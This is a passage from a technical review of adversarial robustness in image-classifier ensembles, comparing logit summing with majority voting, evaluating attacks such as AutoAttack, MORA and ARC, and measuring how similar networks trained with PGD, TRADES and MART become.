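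Devvrit and colleagues also write that most of these pictures fooled only one of the three models. That claim looks too strong given their other figures. On pictures built against the sum, the sum was wrong on 48.1% and a mixed vote was right on 65.22%. The vote was therefore right where the sum was wrong on at least 13.3% of all pictures, or about 28% of the sum's failures. That share could be much higher only if the vote were often wrong where the sum was right, which seems unlikely when the attacker is targeting the sum. A 13.3-point advantage is still large, but it falls by 7.9 points when the attacker targets the vote instead. The remaining 5.4 points are the gap between the two rules when each is attacked directly.

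The following logits are invented, for a perturbed picture of a cat:

| Member | Cat (correct) | Dog | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 1.5 | 0.7 | −0.2 |
| MART | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| PGD training | 2.0 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Sum | 4.7 | 6.3 | 0.3 |

TRADES and MART score "cat" above "dog" by 0.8 and 0.6, while the PGD-trained model scores "dog" above "cat" by 3. A majority vote gives "cat" by two to one, but summing the scores gives "dog" because 3 is larger than the combined margin of 1.4 for "cat".

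An attacker who only wanted to fool the PGD-trained model could stop as soon as "dog" overtook "cat", but one trying to fool the sum benefits from continuing until the lead exceeds 1.4. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes the general weakness of averaging logits, which is that an attacker can focus entirely on one network and push its score for the wrong class high enough to dominate the ensemble.

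### Why the members differ in confidence

Different networks' logits are not on a common scale. Doubling all of a network's logits changes none of its predictions, but it doubles the network's weight when the ensemble sums its members' logits. The scale depends on the training, and the robust losses encourage different scales.

Take a picture with two possible classes, where the correct class leads by 3 before the attack and by 1 after it. Now halve every logit, so that the leads become 1.5 and 0.5. The network is right in all four cases. With β = 6 and natural logarithms, the losses are:

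| Loss | Original logits | Halved logits |
|---|---|---|
| PGD training | 0.31 | 0.47 |
| TRADES | 1.07 | 0.74 |
| MART | 0.67 | 1.05 |

Halving the logits raises the PGD training loss, because the network gives the right answer a lower probability on the perturbed picture. It lowers the TRADES loss, because smaller logits bring the clean and perturbed probabilities closer together. On pictures like this one, TRADES therefore lowers the network's confidence, whereas PGD training raises it.

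MART behaves like PGD training here, since its divergence term almost vanishes on a picture that the network already gets right. So the formulas give a reason for the PGD-trained model to outweigh the TRADES model, but little reason for it to outweigh the MART model. The size of each member's logits would have settled the question, but Devvrit and colleagues don't report it.

The length of training could also affect the size of the logits. Seguin, Ndirango and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Logit Distributions of Adversarially-Trained Deep Neural Networks*, tracked the largest logit for each CIFAR-10 training image over 200 passes through the data. It rose quickly in ordinary training, but in adversarial training it stayed low for most images until very late. A PGD-trained model that trained for longer than its partners might therefore have larger logits, regardless of its loss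 function. Published robust models also differ in calibration. *RobustBench* (2020) found that most, but not all, of the CIFAR-10 models it examined were significantly underconfident.

### When the sum does better

If the members' outputs share a scale, the margin between a member's top two classes is useful information that a vote discards. Seguin and colleagues found that, for an adversarially trained network, a large gap between the top two logits is a strong sign that the prediction will survive an attack. *MixedNUTS* (2024) reports a similar pattern in existing robust CIFAR-10 models, which have tiny confidence margins when they are wrong and moderate ones when they are right. So when outputs are summed, one TRADES model that is clearly right can outweigh two that are narrowly wrong, which is probably why summing works better than voting for three TRADES models.

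Outside image classification, *Robustness Evaluation and Detection of Transferable Adversarial Attacks in ML-Based NIDS* (2026) tested ensembles that detect network intrusions, using perturbations computed on other models. The attacks succeeded 60% of the time against a majority vote and 55% against averaged probabilities. The ensemble members had no adversarial training, so the result shows only that voting isn't always the safer rule.

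The 56.4% from summing logits complicates the argument for mixing losses. In the swap experiment, the mixed vote beat a vote among three TRADES models by 2.4 points. But a developer with three TRADES models could sum their logits instead, with the same amount of computation. The mixed vote leads that ensemble, the best same-loss ensemble with a published AutoAttack score, by about 0.9 points. The 2.4-point gap is the right measure of whether the losses produce different errors under a fixed rule, but the 0.9-point gap is closer to what a developer would gain by mixing them.

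Even the 0.9 points are uncertain, because the two ensembles faced different attacks. A logit sum has a gradient, so AutoAttack can work directly on the scores that decide the prediction. A vote changes in jumps, so the attacker needs a substitute, here the weakest-member attack from the swap experiment. The choice of substitute can change the result substantially, as with the vote of three TRADES models, which scored 58.85% when AutoAttack targeted the members' summed logits and 54.90% when it targeted the weakest member. If a still better attack on votes exists, the mixed vote's 57.32% is too high. The sum's 56.4% could also be too high, but there is less reason to suspect it, so a better attack would be more likely to shrink the lead than to widen it. Variation between training runs could also explain some of a gap this small.

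### Members of similar strength

Much of the mixed sum's trouble could come from including one member that is 7 to 8 points weaker than the others. Devvrit and colleagues checked this with five defences of similar robustness: TRADES, MART, TRADES with self-adaptive training, the progressive-hardening method ATES, and PGD training with hypersphere embedding. They say the five are within 0.7 points of each other, but their AutoAttack figures range from 53.93% to 54.86%, a difference of 0.93 points.

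Choosing three members from five defences, with repeats allowed, gives 35 distinct ensembles. Twenty of these were tested by summing their members' logits: all ten with three different defences, seven with two members of one kind and one of another, and three with a single defence. The best sum reached 57.9%. The ten ensembles with three different defences were then tested by voting, and the best reached 59.17%, using ATES, TRADES with self-adaptive training, and PGD training with hypersphere embedding.

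The best sum is now about 3 points above the strongest single member, whereas the earlier mixed sum was 3 points below it. So equal members seem to remove most of the problem, although Devvrit and colleagues don't say which ensemble gave the 57.9%, and it could be one that repeats a defence. The vote still leads by 1.3 points. The comparison slightly favours the sum, because it takes the best of 20 sums but the best of only ten votes. The difference in attacks probably favours the vote, and it's hard to say which matters more.

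### A sum that is worse than its worst member

In the mixed ensemble, the sum was at least more robust than the PGD-trained model, but this is not guaranteed. *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations* (Dbouk and Shanbhag, 2023) gives an example with two members where the sum fails on every input.

Each input is a point (a, b) in the plane, and the correct label is always class 1. The only inputs are (−1, 2), with probability p, and (−1, −2), with probability 1 − p. Member 1 gives class 1 the score a + b and class 2 the score −(a + b), so it predicts class 1 when a + b is at least zero. Member 2 does the same with a − b. The attacker may move an input by a distance of less than 1/√2, or about 0.71.

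| Input | Member 1's score for class 1 | Member 2's score for class 1 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, 2) | 1 | −3 | −2 |
| (−1, −2) | −3 | 1 | −2 |

Member 1 is right on the first input, which lies 1/√2 from the member's decision boundary, just out of the attacker's reach. It is wrong on the second input, so its adversarial risk is 1 − p. By symmetry, member 2's is p. The summed score is 2a, which is −2 for both inputs, so the ensemble is robust on neither. Its adversarial risk is therefore 1, whereas each member's is ½ when p = ½.

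The sum is already wrong on the unperturbed inputs, so no attacker is needed. Each member's margin is 3 when it is wrong but only 1 when it is right. The robust models in *MixedNUTS* tend to show the opposite pattern, with larger margins when they are right. The construction rules out a general guarantee for logit sums, whereas picking a member at random can never do worse than the worst member. Dbouk and Shanbhag caution that this doesn't mean ensembles with a fixed rule are inherently more vulnerable.

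If more than half the members classify a picture correctly under every permitted perturbation, so does a majority vote. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) proves this for any models with discrete outputs. A sum has no such guarantee, as the cat example shows. But over a whole test set, a vote can do worse than its worst member. Suppose three members classify three pictures, and a different pair of members is wrong on each picture. Each member is then wrong on two of the pictures, and the vote is wrong on all three.

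### What other rules could change

The most direct remedy for a member with oversized logits is to rescale them. In the cat example, dividing the PGD-trained model's logits by 3 changes the totals to 3.4 for "cat" and 3.0 for "dog", so the ensemble correctly predicts "cat". *MixedNUTS* standardises each model's logits to zero mean and unit variance before comparing the models' confidence.

Shifting a member's logits by a constant is not enough to limit its influence, because the shift changes every class total by the same amount. CrossMax, the rule in *Ensemble everything everywhere*, starts with such a shift, subtracting each member's highest score from all its scores. It then subtracts the highest remaining value for each class. Finally, according to *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), it sorts the scores for each class and takes the one at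 a fixed rank. This last step limits the influence of one extreme member.

Rescaling logits can also make a model seem more robust than it is. *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) found overconfident models whose measured robustness dropped significantly when their logits were divided by a suitable constant. A rescaled ensemble therefore needs to be attacked at several logit scales.

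Averaging probabilities limits each member's influence without any choice of scale. One member can favour a wrong class by at most 1, so two members that are each right by more than 0.5 will always outweigh it. *Mixing Classifiers to Alleviate the Accuracy-Robustness Trade-Off* (2023) measured such margins for one robust model under a 20-step PGD attack and found a mean of 0.768 and a median of 0.933 when the model was right. Two members with margins like these would usually outweigh a wrong third, but underconfident members would not. In the cat example, TRADES and MART favour "cat" by only 0.34 and 0.24 in probability, while the PGD-trained model favours "dog" by 0.90, so the average is still wrong. Devvrit and colleagues publish no result for averaged probabilities, so their data don't show how much of the 5.4-point gap this rule would close.

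Weighting the votes does very little with three members. As long as each has less than half the total weight, any two still outvote the third, so the weights matter only when all three disagree. A member with more than half the weight decides every case alone. *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (2020) instead rejects any input on which no class has a majority. This prevents a split from producing a wrong label, but leaves some inputs with no label.

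Weights have a more gradual effect on logits or probabilities. *CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) weights each member's probabilities by its certified accuracy, the share of inputs on which its robustness is provable, and compares this with the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to the members' probability lists. The median did better at small perturbations, where members were confident, and the weighting did better at larger ones. The result may not carry over to mixed-loss ensembles, because the networks differ in training noise and not in robust loss, and the defence relies partly on hiding gradients. In the cat example, weighting the three models in proportion to their robust accuracies would cut the PGD-trained model's share only from 33% to 30%, and the weighted sum would still give "dog".

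## Can a weak attack make diversity look useful?

Researchers usually measure the gain from diversity by attacking a mixed-loss ensemble and a same-loss one and comparing their accuracy under attack. The measured gain is right if the attack misses equally many harmful perturbations on both ensembles, because the errors cancel. But if it misses more on the diverse ensemble, the excess looks like a benefit of diversity.

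### Why ensembles are hard to attack

PGD needs a score that changes smoothly with the pixels, but a majority vote changes only in jumps. If all three members choose the correct class, almost any tiny change to the image leaves the vote unchanged. The gradient is then zero, so the attacker needs a substitute for the vote.

When an ensemble sums its members' logits, diverse members can pull the gradient of the sum in opposite directions. If brightening a pixel hurts one member and helps another, the two effects nearly cancel. Some of this is real robustness, because the change leaves the sum about where it was. But PGD uses only the gradient at the current image, so it can stall even when a harmful perturbation exists further away.

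### Four ways to attack a vote

Devvrit and colleagues tested four replacements for the missing gradient. An attacker can combine most of them with any standard search, such as PGD or FAB.

1. Attack the logit sum. The attacker pretends that the ensemble adds its members' logits, and hopes that a perturbation that fools the sum also fools the vote. Devvrit and colleagues describe this as the only method in use at the time.
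2. Attack the least confident correct member. This is the attack behind the main results of the swap experiment. The target can change from one small step to the next, and the attacker stops once the vote is wrong.
3. Add up the attack losses. The attacker computes the C&W loss of each member and runs PGD on the total.
4. Attack every majority. The attacker does the same with only two of the three members, once for each of the three pairs.

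The third attack tries to fool every member, although fooling a majority is enough. Suppose perturbation A fools two members and leaves the third right by a margin of 3, while perturbation B leaves all three right by 0.5. Only A defeats the vote. In the setting that Devvrit and colleagues use, a member's C&W loss is capped at zero once the member is wrong, so A scores −3 in total and B scores −1.5, and the attack selects B. If the attack counted only the two members that A fools, A would score 0 and B would score −1, and it would select A.

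The fourth attack removes this problem, but Devvrit and colleagues report only the lowest accuracy for any single pair over the whole test set. A picture that withstands the attack on that pair can still be misclassified under the attack on another. Counting a picture as misclassified if the attack on any of the three pairs succeeds would give a lower accuracy and a better estimate of the share of pictures on which at least two members are jointly vulnerable.

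The second attack was the strongest, but it compares probabilities across members, which is a weakness because models trained with different losses may not be equally confident. If the PGD-trained model is overconfident, as its influence on the logit sum suggests, the attacker may keep stepping against TRADES and MART when the PGD-trained model would be easier to fool. This can't happen to the same degree with three TRADES models.

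### How much of the gain depends on the attack

These results are for two majority-vote ensembles. One combines three TRADES models, and the other combines a PGD-trained model, a TRADES model and a MART model. The Brendel & Bethge (B&B) attack starts from an image that the model clearly misclassifies and moves along the decision boundary towards the original image. RayS uses only the predicted labels.

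| Attack on the vote | TRADES × 3 | Mixed trio | Apparent gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAB on the logit sum | 70.10% | 77.05% | 7.0 |
| AutoAttack on the logit sum | 58.85% | 65.22% | 6.4 |
| PGD on the logit sum | 57.18% | 63.18% | 6.0 |
| PGD on the least confident correct member | 58.88% | 63.29% | 4.4 |
| Summed C&W losses, all three members | 58.60% | 61.26% | 2.7 |
| AutoAttack on the least confident correct member | 54.90% | 57.32% | 2.4 |
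| Stronger FAB on the least confident correct member | 56.62% | 59.03% | 2.4 |
| Summed C&W losses, worst pair | 58.28% | 60.59% | 2.3 |
| B&B on the least confident correct member | 56.90% | 58.68% | 1.8 |
| RayS | 62.60% | 62.57% | 0.0 |

Mixing the losses seems to add 6.0 points of accuracy under PGD on the logit sum, but 2.4 under the strongest attack. The weaker attack overstates the TRADES trio's accuracy by at least 2.3 points and the mixed trio's by at least 5.9. The 3.6-point difference between those errors accounts for the rest of the apparent gain.

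This has the same cause as the fragility of the mixed logit sum. An attack on that sum mainly fools the PGD-trained model, so the vote loses only one member. The logits of three TRADES models are on a similar scale, so an attack on their sum has to weaken several of the models and more often defeats the vote as well.

When they target the logit sum, AutoAttack and FAB fool the vote less often than plain PGD does, although they are generally stronger attacks. FAB stops when the sum is only just wrong, and two members may still be right, which would keep the vote correct. Something similar probably happens with AutoAttack.

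Against the mixed trio, RayS left 62.57% of pictures correctly classified, fewer than the 65.22% left by AutoAttack through the logit sum, even though RayS used only predicted labels and had no access to gradients or scores. AutoAttack therefore missed some perturbations that fool the mixed trio. Against three TRADES models, AutoAttack was the stronger attack.

The lack of any gain under RayS is harder to interpret. Devvrit and colleagues ran it on about 2,500 pictures, so each accuracy has a standard error of about one point. If both ensembles were tested on the same pictures and their results differed on one in ten, the standard error of the gain is about 0.6 points, and a true gain of 2.4 points under this attack would probably have shown up. If they were tested on different random samples, the standard error is about 1.4 points, and chance could plausibly have hidden such a gain. RayS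 also caused errors on far fewer pictures than the best attack. Mixing may help only on pictures where a harmful perturbation is hard to find, and RayS would then not reveal the benefit.

The gain is about 2 points under most of the attacks that target individual members, which is some evidence that it is real. But most of these attacks choose their target by the same confidence rule, so they could miss the same adversarial examples.

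### Defences that relied on diversity alone

The swap experiment started from members that adversarial training had already made robust. Researchers had earlier tried to do without adversarial training. They trained ordinary networks, each easy to fool, to differ from one another, hoping that no single perturbation would fool them all. This would have avoided most of the loss in clean accuracy that adversarial training causes.

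ADP (Pang et al., 2019) rewards ensemble members for spreading probability differently over the wrong classes. GAL (Kariyappa and Qureshi, 2019) penalises members whose gradients point the same way. DVERGE (2020) trains each member on perturbations made for the others, and TRS (2021) combines a gradient penalty with one that keeps the loss smooth.

The ADP paper reported 48.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.01, about a third of the usual radius. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-examined ADP and 12 other published defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. Before running any experiments, they noticed two oddities. ADP appeared to beat a leading adversarially trained model at ε = 0.02, with 30.4% accuracy against 27.8%, and PGD tended to lower accuracy more when it started from the original image than when it started from a random point nearby.

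The original tests used ten steps of size ε/10. Ten such steps from the unperturbed image reach the edge of the perturbation set only if they all go in the same direction. They can't reach the opposite edge from a random start on the wrong side. This probably explains the second oddity.

Tramèr and colleagues then improved the attack one change at a time, using the developers' own trained models:

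| Change to the attack on ADP (ε = 0.01) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| Original settings | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs per picture | 7% |
| B&B attack on the remaining pictures | 5% |
| B&B repeated a few times | 0% |

More than half of the fall came from the two cheapest changes, larger steps and more of them.

Two other ensembles did little better. One assigned each member a different yes-or-no task and decoded the answers like an error-correcting code. Tramèr and colleagues cut its reported accuracy of 57% at ε = 0.031 to below 5% by removing some numerically unstable operations, changing the loss and targeting each wrong class in turn. The other, EMPIR, takes a majority vote among three networks with different numerical precisions. Running 100 steps of PGD on the members' averaged probabilities cut its accuracy to 1.5%.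 Tramèr and colleagues note that this loss is poorly suited to a vote that two members can decide, but the attack still worked because the members were so weak.

### MORA

DVERGE and TRS came out too late to be included in that re-evaluation. *MORA* (Yu, Gao and Xu, 2022) tested both, along with ADP and GAL, using an attack that adjusts each ensemble member's weight at every step.

For a member m, let k_m be the score of the correct class minus the highest wrong score, and let k_E be the same margin for the whole ensemble. The member's weight is the rate at which the ensemble's margin responds to its own:

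$$\lambda_m = \frac{\partial k_E}{\partial k_m}$$

MORA sets a member's weight to zero once that member is wrong. For a logit sum, all members that are still right get equal weight. For a vote, Yu and colleagues replace each member's all-or-nothing ballot with a soft one, and the weight becomes proportional to s_w(1 + s_c − s_w), where s_c and s_w are the soft ballot's shares for the correct class and the leading wrong class. A member split 0.55 to 0.45 gets a weight of 0.495 before scaling, while one split 0.99 to 0.01 gets 0.020, so the member that is nearly fooled gets about 25 times as much weight. Devvrit and colleagues' rule also favours weak members, but it attacks only one at each step, whereas MORA can attack several and also blends in the ensemble's own loss.

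How much earlier figures overstated robustness depended heavily on how the ensembles combined their members. At ε = 0.01, MORA lowered Yu and colleagues' baseline accuracies by 6 to 41 points when the ensembles voted. When the same defences summed their logits, the drop was under 4 points for ADP, DVERGE and TRS, and 15 to 25 for GAL. AutoAttack did not always lower accuracy as far as MORA did. Against a vote of eight GAL members, AutoAttack left 31.4% accuracy and MORA left 20.2%.

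MORA also reversed a comparison between voting and summing. Yu and colleagues tested a three-member DVERGE ensemble with adversarial training added, at ε = 0.03:

| Attack | Vote | Logit sum |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 55.4% | 44.7% |
| AutoAttack | 40.0% | 42.7% |
| MORA, targeting each wrong class | 38.2% | 42.6% |

The vote looks 10.7 points more robust than the sum under PGD, but it is 4.4 points less robust under MORA. The sum's accuracy barely changes between the two attacks because PGD could already attack it properly.

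This matters for the mixed-loss ensemble, where voting beat summing by 5.4 points. That comparison used a much better attack on the vote than plain PGD, and the ensemble's members were trained separately with different losses, so the result need not reverse. But AutoAttack still overestimated the DVERGE vote's robustness by 1.7 points, and an error of that size in the mixed trio alone would remove most of its 2.4-point gain over three TRADES models. If MORA lowered both trios' scores equally, the gain would remain. Yu and colleagues tested neither trio.

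### The 2025 retest

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *On the Diversity of Adversarial Ensemble Learning*, retrained these defences and attacked them on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.03, close to the usual 8/255. Their ensembles had eight small ResNet-20 networks, like Yu and colleagues' largest ensembles. The table compares their AutoAttack results with Yu and colleagues' results for averaged probabilities. The "earlier" columns give the accuracies that Yu and colleagues took from previous reports or reproduced from published code.

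| Defence, eight members | ε = 0.01, earlier | ε = 0.01, MORA | ε = 0.03, earlier | ε = 0.03, MORA | ε = 0.03, AutoAttack (Guo and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 20.2% | 1.3% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GAL | 56.3% | 27.4% | 1.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| DVERGE | 59.6% | 55.6% | 9.2% | 2.3% | 1.7% |
| TRS | 23.6% | 15.6% | 2.3% | 0.0% | 32.6% |
| iGAT | – | – | – | – | 12.1% |
| ADP with adversarial training | – | – | – | – | 42.2% |

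ADP, GAL and DVERGE have almost no robustness left at ε = 0.03, and the two teams' results agree closely. The robustness originally reported for GAL and DVERGE was already low at this radius. Their high figures were for ε = 0.01, where DVERGE's dropped by only 4 points. Training members to differ can therefore protect an ensemble against very small perturbations, but at ε = 0.02 MORA cut DVERGE's accuracy to 16.9%.

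The two results for TRS contradict each other. Guo and colleagues count TRS among the methods that use adversarial training, so they may have trained its members on larger perturbations than Yu and colleagues did. Its accuracy fell only from 39.4% under a single-step gradient attack to 32.6% under AutoAttack, which suggests moderate robustness rather than gradient masking.

iGAT starts from ADP with adversarial training and shares out perturbations of the whole ensemble among the members as training examples. Its 12.1% is puzzling, because the method it builds on kept 42.2%. A stronger attack doesn't explain the gap, since iGAT had only 20.0% accuracy after a single gradient step, against 55.5% for the other ensemble. The retrained iGAT models seem to have been weak from the start. This could reflect the small networks or the training settings, so the figure is poor evidence against the method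 in general.

ADP did much better when combined with adversarial training, but the diversity term may have contributed little to the improvement. The eight-member ensemble kept 46.6% accuracy under 40-step PGD. *Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* reports 45.7% for a single adversarially trained ResNet-20 under PGD at the slightly larger radius of 8/255. The training details differ, so this is only a rough comparison.

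The retest also shows that a defence can seem robust until the attack runs for longer. On MNIST digits, DVERGE's accuracy was 74.9% after one gradient step, 37.5% after ten, 5.8% after 40 and zero under AutoAttack. No attack was strongest against every ensemble. AutoAttack reduced accuracy slightly more than MORA did for most of these ensembles, and far more for PDD, a defence that uses dropout to vary the members' features. PDD's accuracy was 9.5% under MORA and 1.0% under AutoAttack. Yu and colleagues, however, had found several ensembles on which MORA was clearly stronger.

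### Randomised ensembles and ARC

When an ensemble picks a member at random, the natural attack is PGD on the members' average loss, weighted by each member's probability of being picked. This attack properly accounts for the randomness but can still fail badly.

Suppose an image is at the origin of a plane, and an attacker may move it by a distance of up to 1. Member 1 is wrong once the first coordinate passes 0.9, and member 2 is wrong once the second does. Moving the image the full distance along either axis fools one member, so an ensemble that picks one of the two at random, with equal probability, is wrong half the time. But the average gradient points along the diagonal, and a full step in that direction ends at (0.71, 0.71), where both members are still right. If each member's margin is 0.9 minus its coordinate, the average cross-entropy is 0.60 at that point and 0.54 at the end of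 an axis, so even a perfect search for the highest average loss would choose a perturbation that fools neither member.

*Adversarial Vulnerability of Randomized Ensembles* proposes a different search called ARC (attacking randomized ensembles of classifiers). ARC works through the members in turn, starting with the one the ensemble is most likely to draw. It treats each member as linear near the current picture, estimates the shortest route to the decision boundary, and moves far enough in that direction to cross it. It then scales the perturbation back to the permitted size and keeps the change only if the ensemble's expected accuracy has not risen. ARC repeats this over many small steps. If the members are linear two-class classifiers that all classify the input correctly, ARC provably finds a harmful perturbation whenever one exists, though not necessarily the worst one.

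The main target was a randomised pair of networks, the first adversarially trained and the second trained on attacks against the first. With ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the first network alone had 45.7% robust accuracy, while the pair had 61.1% under PGD on the average loss and 40.7% under ARC. Across five architectures, the pair appeared to gain 9 to 15 points over the first network under PGD but lost 3 to 6 under ARC. It was best to use the first network about nine times in ten under PGD, but every time under ARC.

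More effort did not strengthen the old attack. Adding random starting points to PGD raised the measured accuracy from 61.1% to 62.8%, and ten restarts raised it to 63.0%. Likewise, in the plane example, a better search for a high average loss finds the harmless point more reliably.

ARC also showed that transfer can be a misleading measure of diversity, because perturbations made for one member may rarely fool another even when a single perturbation can fool most of them. Three DVERGE members each withstood about 87% of the perturbations that PGD had computed on another member, which suggests that their weaknesses hardly overlap. But as a randomised ensemble at 8/255, they kept 43.4% accuracy under PGD on the average loss and 14.9% under ARC. Accuracy here is the average share of members that are right, so ARC's perturbations fooled about 2.6 of the three members on average.

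### What a sound test needs

The attack needs a loss that is highest when the ensemble is wrong under the rule it actually uses to combine its members' predictions. Tramèr and colleagues call such a loss consistent. For a vote of three, the median of the members' C&W losses (without the cap at zero) would work, because it is positive exactly when at least two members are wrong. Its gradient involves only one member at a time, so the search could still stall, and it makes sense to attack each pair as well. If two fooled members choose different wrong classes, the vote is a three-way tie, and the correct class may still win a random tie-break. On CIFAR-10, a thorough tester would therefore push each of the three pairs towards each of the nine wrong classes, which takes 27 searches per picture. Large ensembles need much more computation, as nine members have 126 possible majorities of five.

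Testers should also increase the attack's steps and restarts until accuracy stops falling, separately for each ensemble, because settings that are strong enough for three TRADES models may be too weak for a mixed trio. They should add attacks that work on different principles, such as B&B and a label-only attack, and count a picture as lost if any attack succeeds. The best single member and the same-loss ensemble need equally strong attacks, or the comparison will understate the benefit of diversity.

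Running an attack at a very large radius is a simple way to check whether it works. At ε = 0.5, on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can get more than 10% right on ten equally common classes. The reported accuracy of the error-correcting ensemble at that radius was nearly 40%. Its developers took the falling accuracy as a sign of robustness, but Tramèr and colleagues recognised that the attack was failing.

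Finally, developers need to release the trained members. Tramèr and colleagues could correct the ADP figure within a year or so because they had the original weights and code, and MORA and ARC could be run on DVERGE models because those had been published. If the members of the mixed trio were released, anyone could run MORA on them and measure how much of the 2.4-point gain remains.

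## Does robust training make networks more alike?

An ensemble of robustly trained networks would gain little if every robust loss pushed them towards the same features, which are patterns in the picture, such as an ear or a texture, that a network detects and uses. This is a reasonable concern because an adversarially trained network can't safely rely on patterns that a small perturbation could erase or fake. That leaves fewer patterns to use, and they are roughly the same whether the network is trained with PGD, TRADES or MART.

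The best-known claim that robust training makes networks more alike comes from Jones, Springer and colleagues (2022), in *If you've trained one you've trained them all*. They found that ImageNet networks with different architectures become more similar inside as they become more robust, and concluded that robust networks tend towards one universal set of representations. A network's representation of a picture is the list of numbers that one of its layers outputs. Most comparisons use the second-to-last layer, whose outputs the last layer turns into class scores.

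### Comparing the features of two networks

Neuron 12 in one network has no particular counterpart in another, so researchers can't compare representations number by number. The most common solution is centred kernel alignment (CKA). The researcher shows the same pictures to both networks and stores each network's outputs in a matrix, R or R′, with one row per picture and one column per neuron. After subtracting each column's mean, linear CKA is

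$$\mathrm{CKA}(R, R') = \frac{\lVert R'^{\top} R \rVert_F^2}{\lVert R^{\top} R \rVert_F \, \lVert R'^{\top} R' \rVert_F}$$

where ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 if the two sets of representations differ only by a rotation and a change of scale, and 0 if no neuron in one network correlates with any neuron in the other. Roughly, two networks score highly if they treat the same pairs of pictures as alike.

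*A Better Metric of Neural Network Similarity* (Jones, 2022) explains a weakness of CKA. Suppose one network recognises cats by their ears and another by their tails. Most photographs that show one also show the other, so the networks' outputs correlate and CKA is high, even though the networks use different features.

Image inversion separates the two features. The researcher takes a photograph of a toucan and adjusts its pixels until the tail network represents it like a photograph of a cat. The toucan now has a cat's tail but no cat's ears, so the ear network doesn't respond to it. Features that merely occur together therefore raise CKA much less when it is computed on such inverted images.

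Nine ImageNet architectures had an average CKA (centered kernel alignment, a measure of how similar their representations are) of 0.67 on ordinary pictures and much lower scores on inverted ones. Making one architecture more robust raised its similarity to every other architecture, whether or not that one was also robust.

This matters for ensembles because architecture is otherwise a good source of variety. *Similarity of Neural Architectures using Adversarial Attack Transferability* (2022) compared 69 ImageNet networks by how well attacks transfer between them, and found that changing the architecture matters more than changing the initialisation, learning rate or weight decay. Robust training may reduce that variety. But Jones and colleagues varied the architecture and the level of robustness, so their results don't show whether different robust losses lead to the same features.

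### What two networks both ignore

Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances*, developed a similar method at about the same time. They start from random noise and adjust it until a first network, m₁, represents it almost exactly like a given photograph. If m₂ also represents the two pictures alike, the networks share an invariance, meaning that both ignore the same change. With X for the photographs and X′ for their altered counterparts, the measure is

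$$\mathrm{STIR}(m_2 \mid m_1) = \text{average over } X' \text{ of } \mathrm{CKA}\left(m_2(X), m_2(X')\right)$$

The order matters, because m₂ may ignore everything m₁ ignores and more. The table gives results for pairs of ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 from different random initialisations. In the worst-case column, the search is also designed to make m₂'s two representations as different as possible.

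| Pair of networks | CKA on ordinary pictures | STIR, both directions | Worst-case STIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both with ordinary training | 0.967 | 0.605 and 0.562 | 0.085 and 0.064 |
| Both with PGD training | 0.937 | 0.934 and 0.939 | 0.096 and 0.078 |
| One of each | 0.536 | 0.405 and 0.509 | 0.054 and 0.070 |

The two ordinary networks are slightly more alike than the two robust ones when measured by CKA, but the robust pair is far more alike when measured by STIR. PGD training also gave ResNet and VGG networks high STIR scores with each other, although their architectures are quite different.

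The worst-case scores are close to zero even for the PGD-trained pair, so a deliberate search can find pictures on which these two networks differ sharply. However, such pictures may be of no use to an attacker. In a related search, the L2 distance (the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes) between the altered pictures and the originals was 16 to 17 for the PGD-trained pair and about 8.6 for the ordinary pair, while the perturbations in training had a limit of 1. The search didn't limit the distance from the original, so we can't use it to judge how differently the two networks behave within the perturbation set.

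### PGD training, TRADES and MART compared directly

Nanda and colleagues also trained one ResNet-18 with each of the three robust losses. The networks had similar clean and robust accuracy, but STIR between them was mostly around 0.5, well below the 0.93 for two PGD-trained networks. The pair of PGD and TRADES networks scored higher than the other pairs. All the scores were much higher on VGG16, although the pair of PGD and MART networks still scored lower than the others.

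Another result from the same paper suggests that similarity depends more on the loss than on the level of robustness. A network trained by PGD with a single attack step had 34.6% robust accuracy and one trained with the usual ten steps had 51.5%, yet STIR between them was 0.93 in one direction and 0.86 in the other. So two networks with the same loss but very different robustness were more similar than most pairs with different losses and similar robustness. The comparison is rough, because the 0.5 describes a trend across all layers.

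Nanda and colleagues give the weight β as 0.1 in their main text and 1.0 in their appendix, so the value they used is uncertain. A β of 1.0 fits better with their claim of similar robust accuracy, since Zhang and colleagues found that TRADES gives little robustness at β = 0.1. Both values are far below the 6 used in the swap experiment, so the networks Nanda and colleagues trained may differ from those of Devvrit and colleagues.

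Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani (*Beyond Activation Alignment*, 2026) compare ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 with either an ordinary loss or one of the same three robust losses. They measure how strongly a representation responds to small changes in the picture. If J is the matrix of derivatives of the representation with respect to the inputs, JᵀJ describes which directions of change the network amplifies and which it suppresses. They restrict this matrix to a chosen set of directions, average it over many pictures, and compute a distance between the averages for different networks.

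On this scale, ordinary and robust networks were 0.99 to 1.22 apart. PGD training and TRADES were 0.28 apart, TRADES and MART 0.22, and PGD training and MART about zero. Some of the robust networks therefore differed in sensitivity, but much less from each other than from ordinary networks.

Together with the gains from mixing losses in a vote, these studies give three different answers about which losses are most alike:

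| What was compared | Most similar pair | Odd one out |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that both networks ignore (Nanda and colleagues) | PGD training and TRADES | MART |
| Response to small changes (Yavari and Zamani Esfahlani) | PGD training and MART | TRADES |
| Gain from mixing in a vote (Devvrit and colleagues) | TRADES and MART | PGD training |

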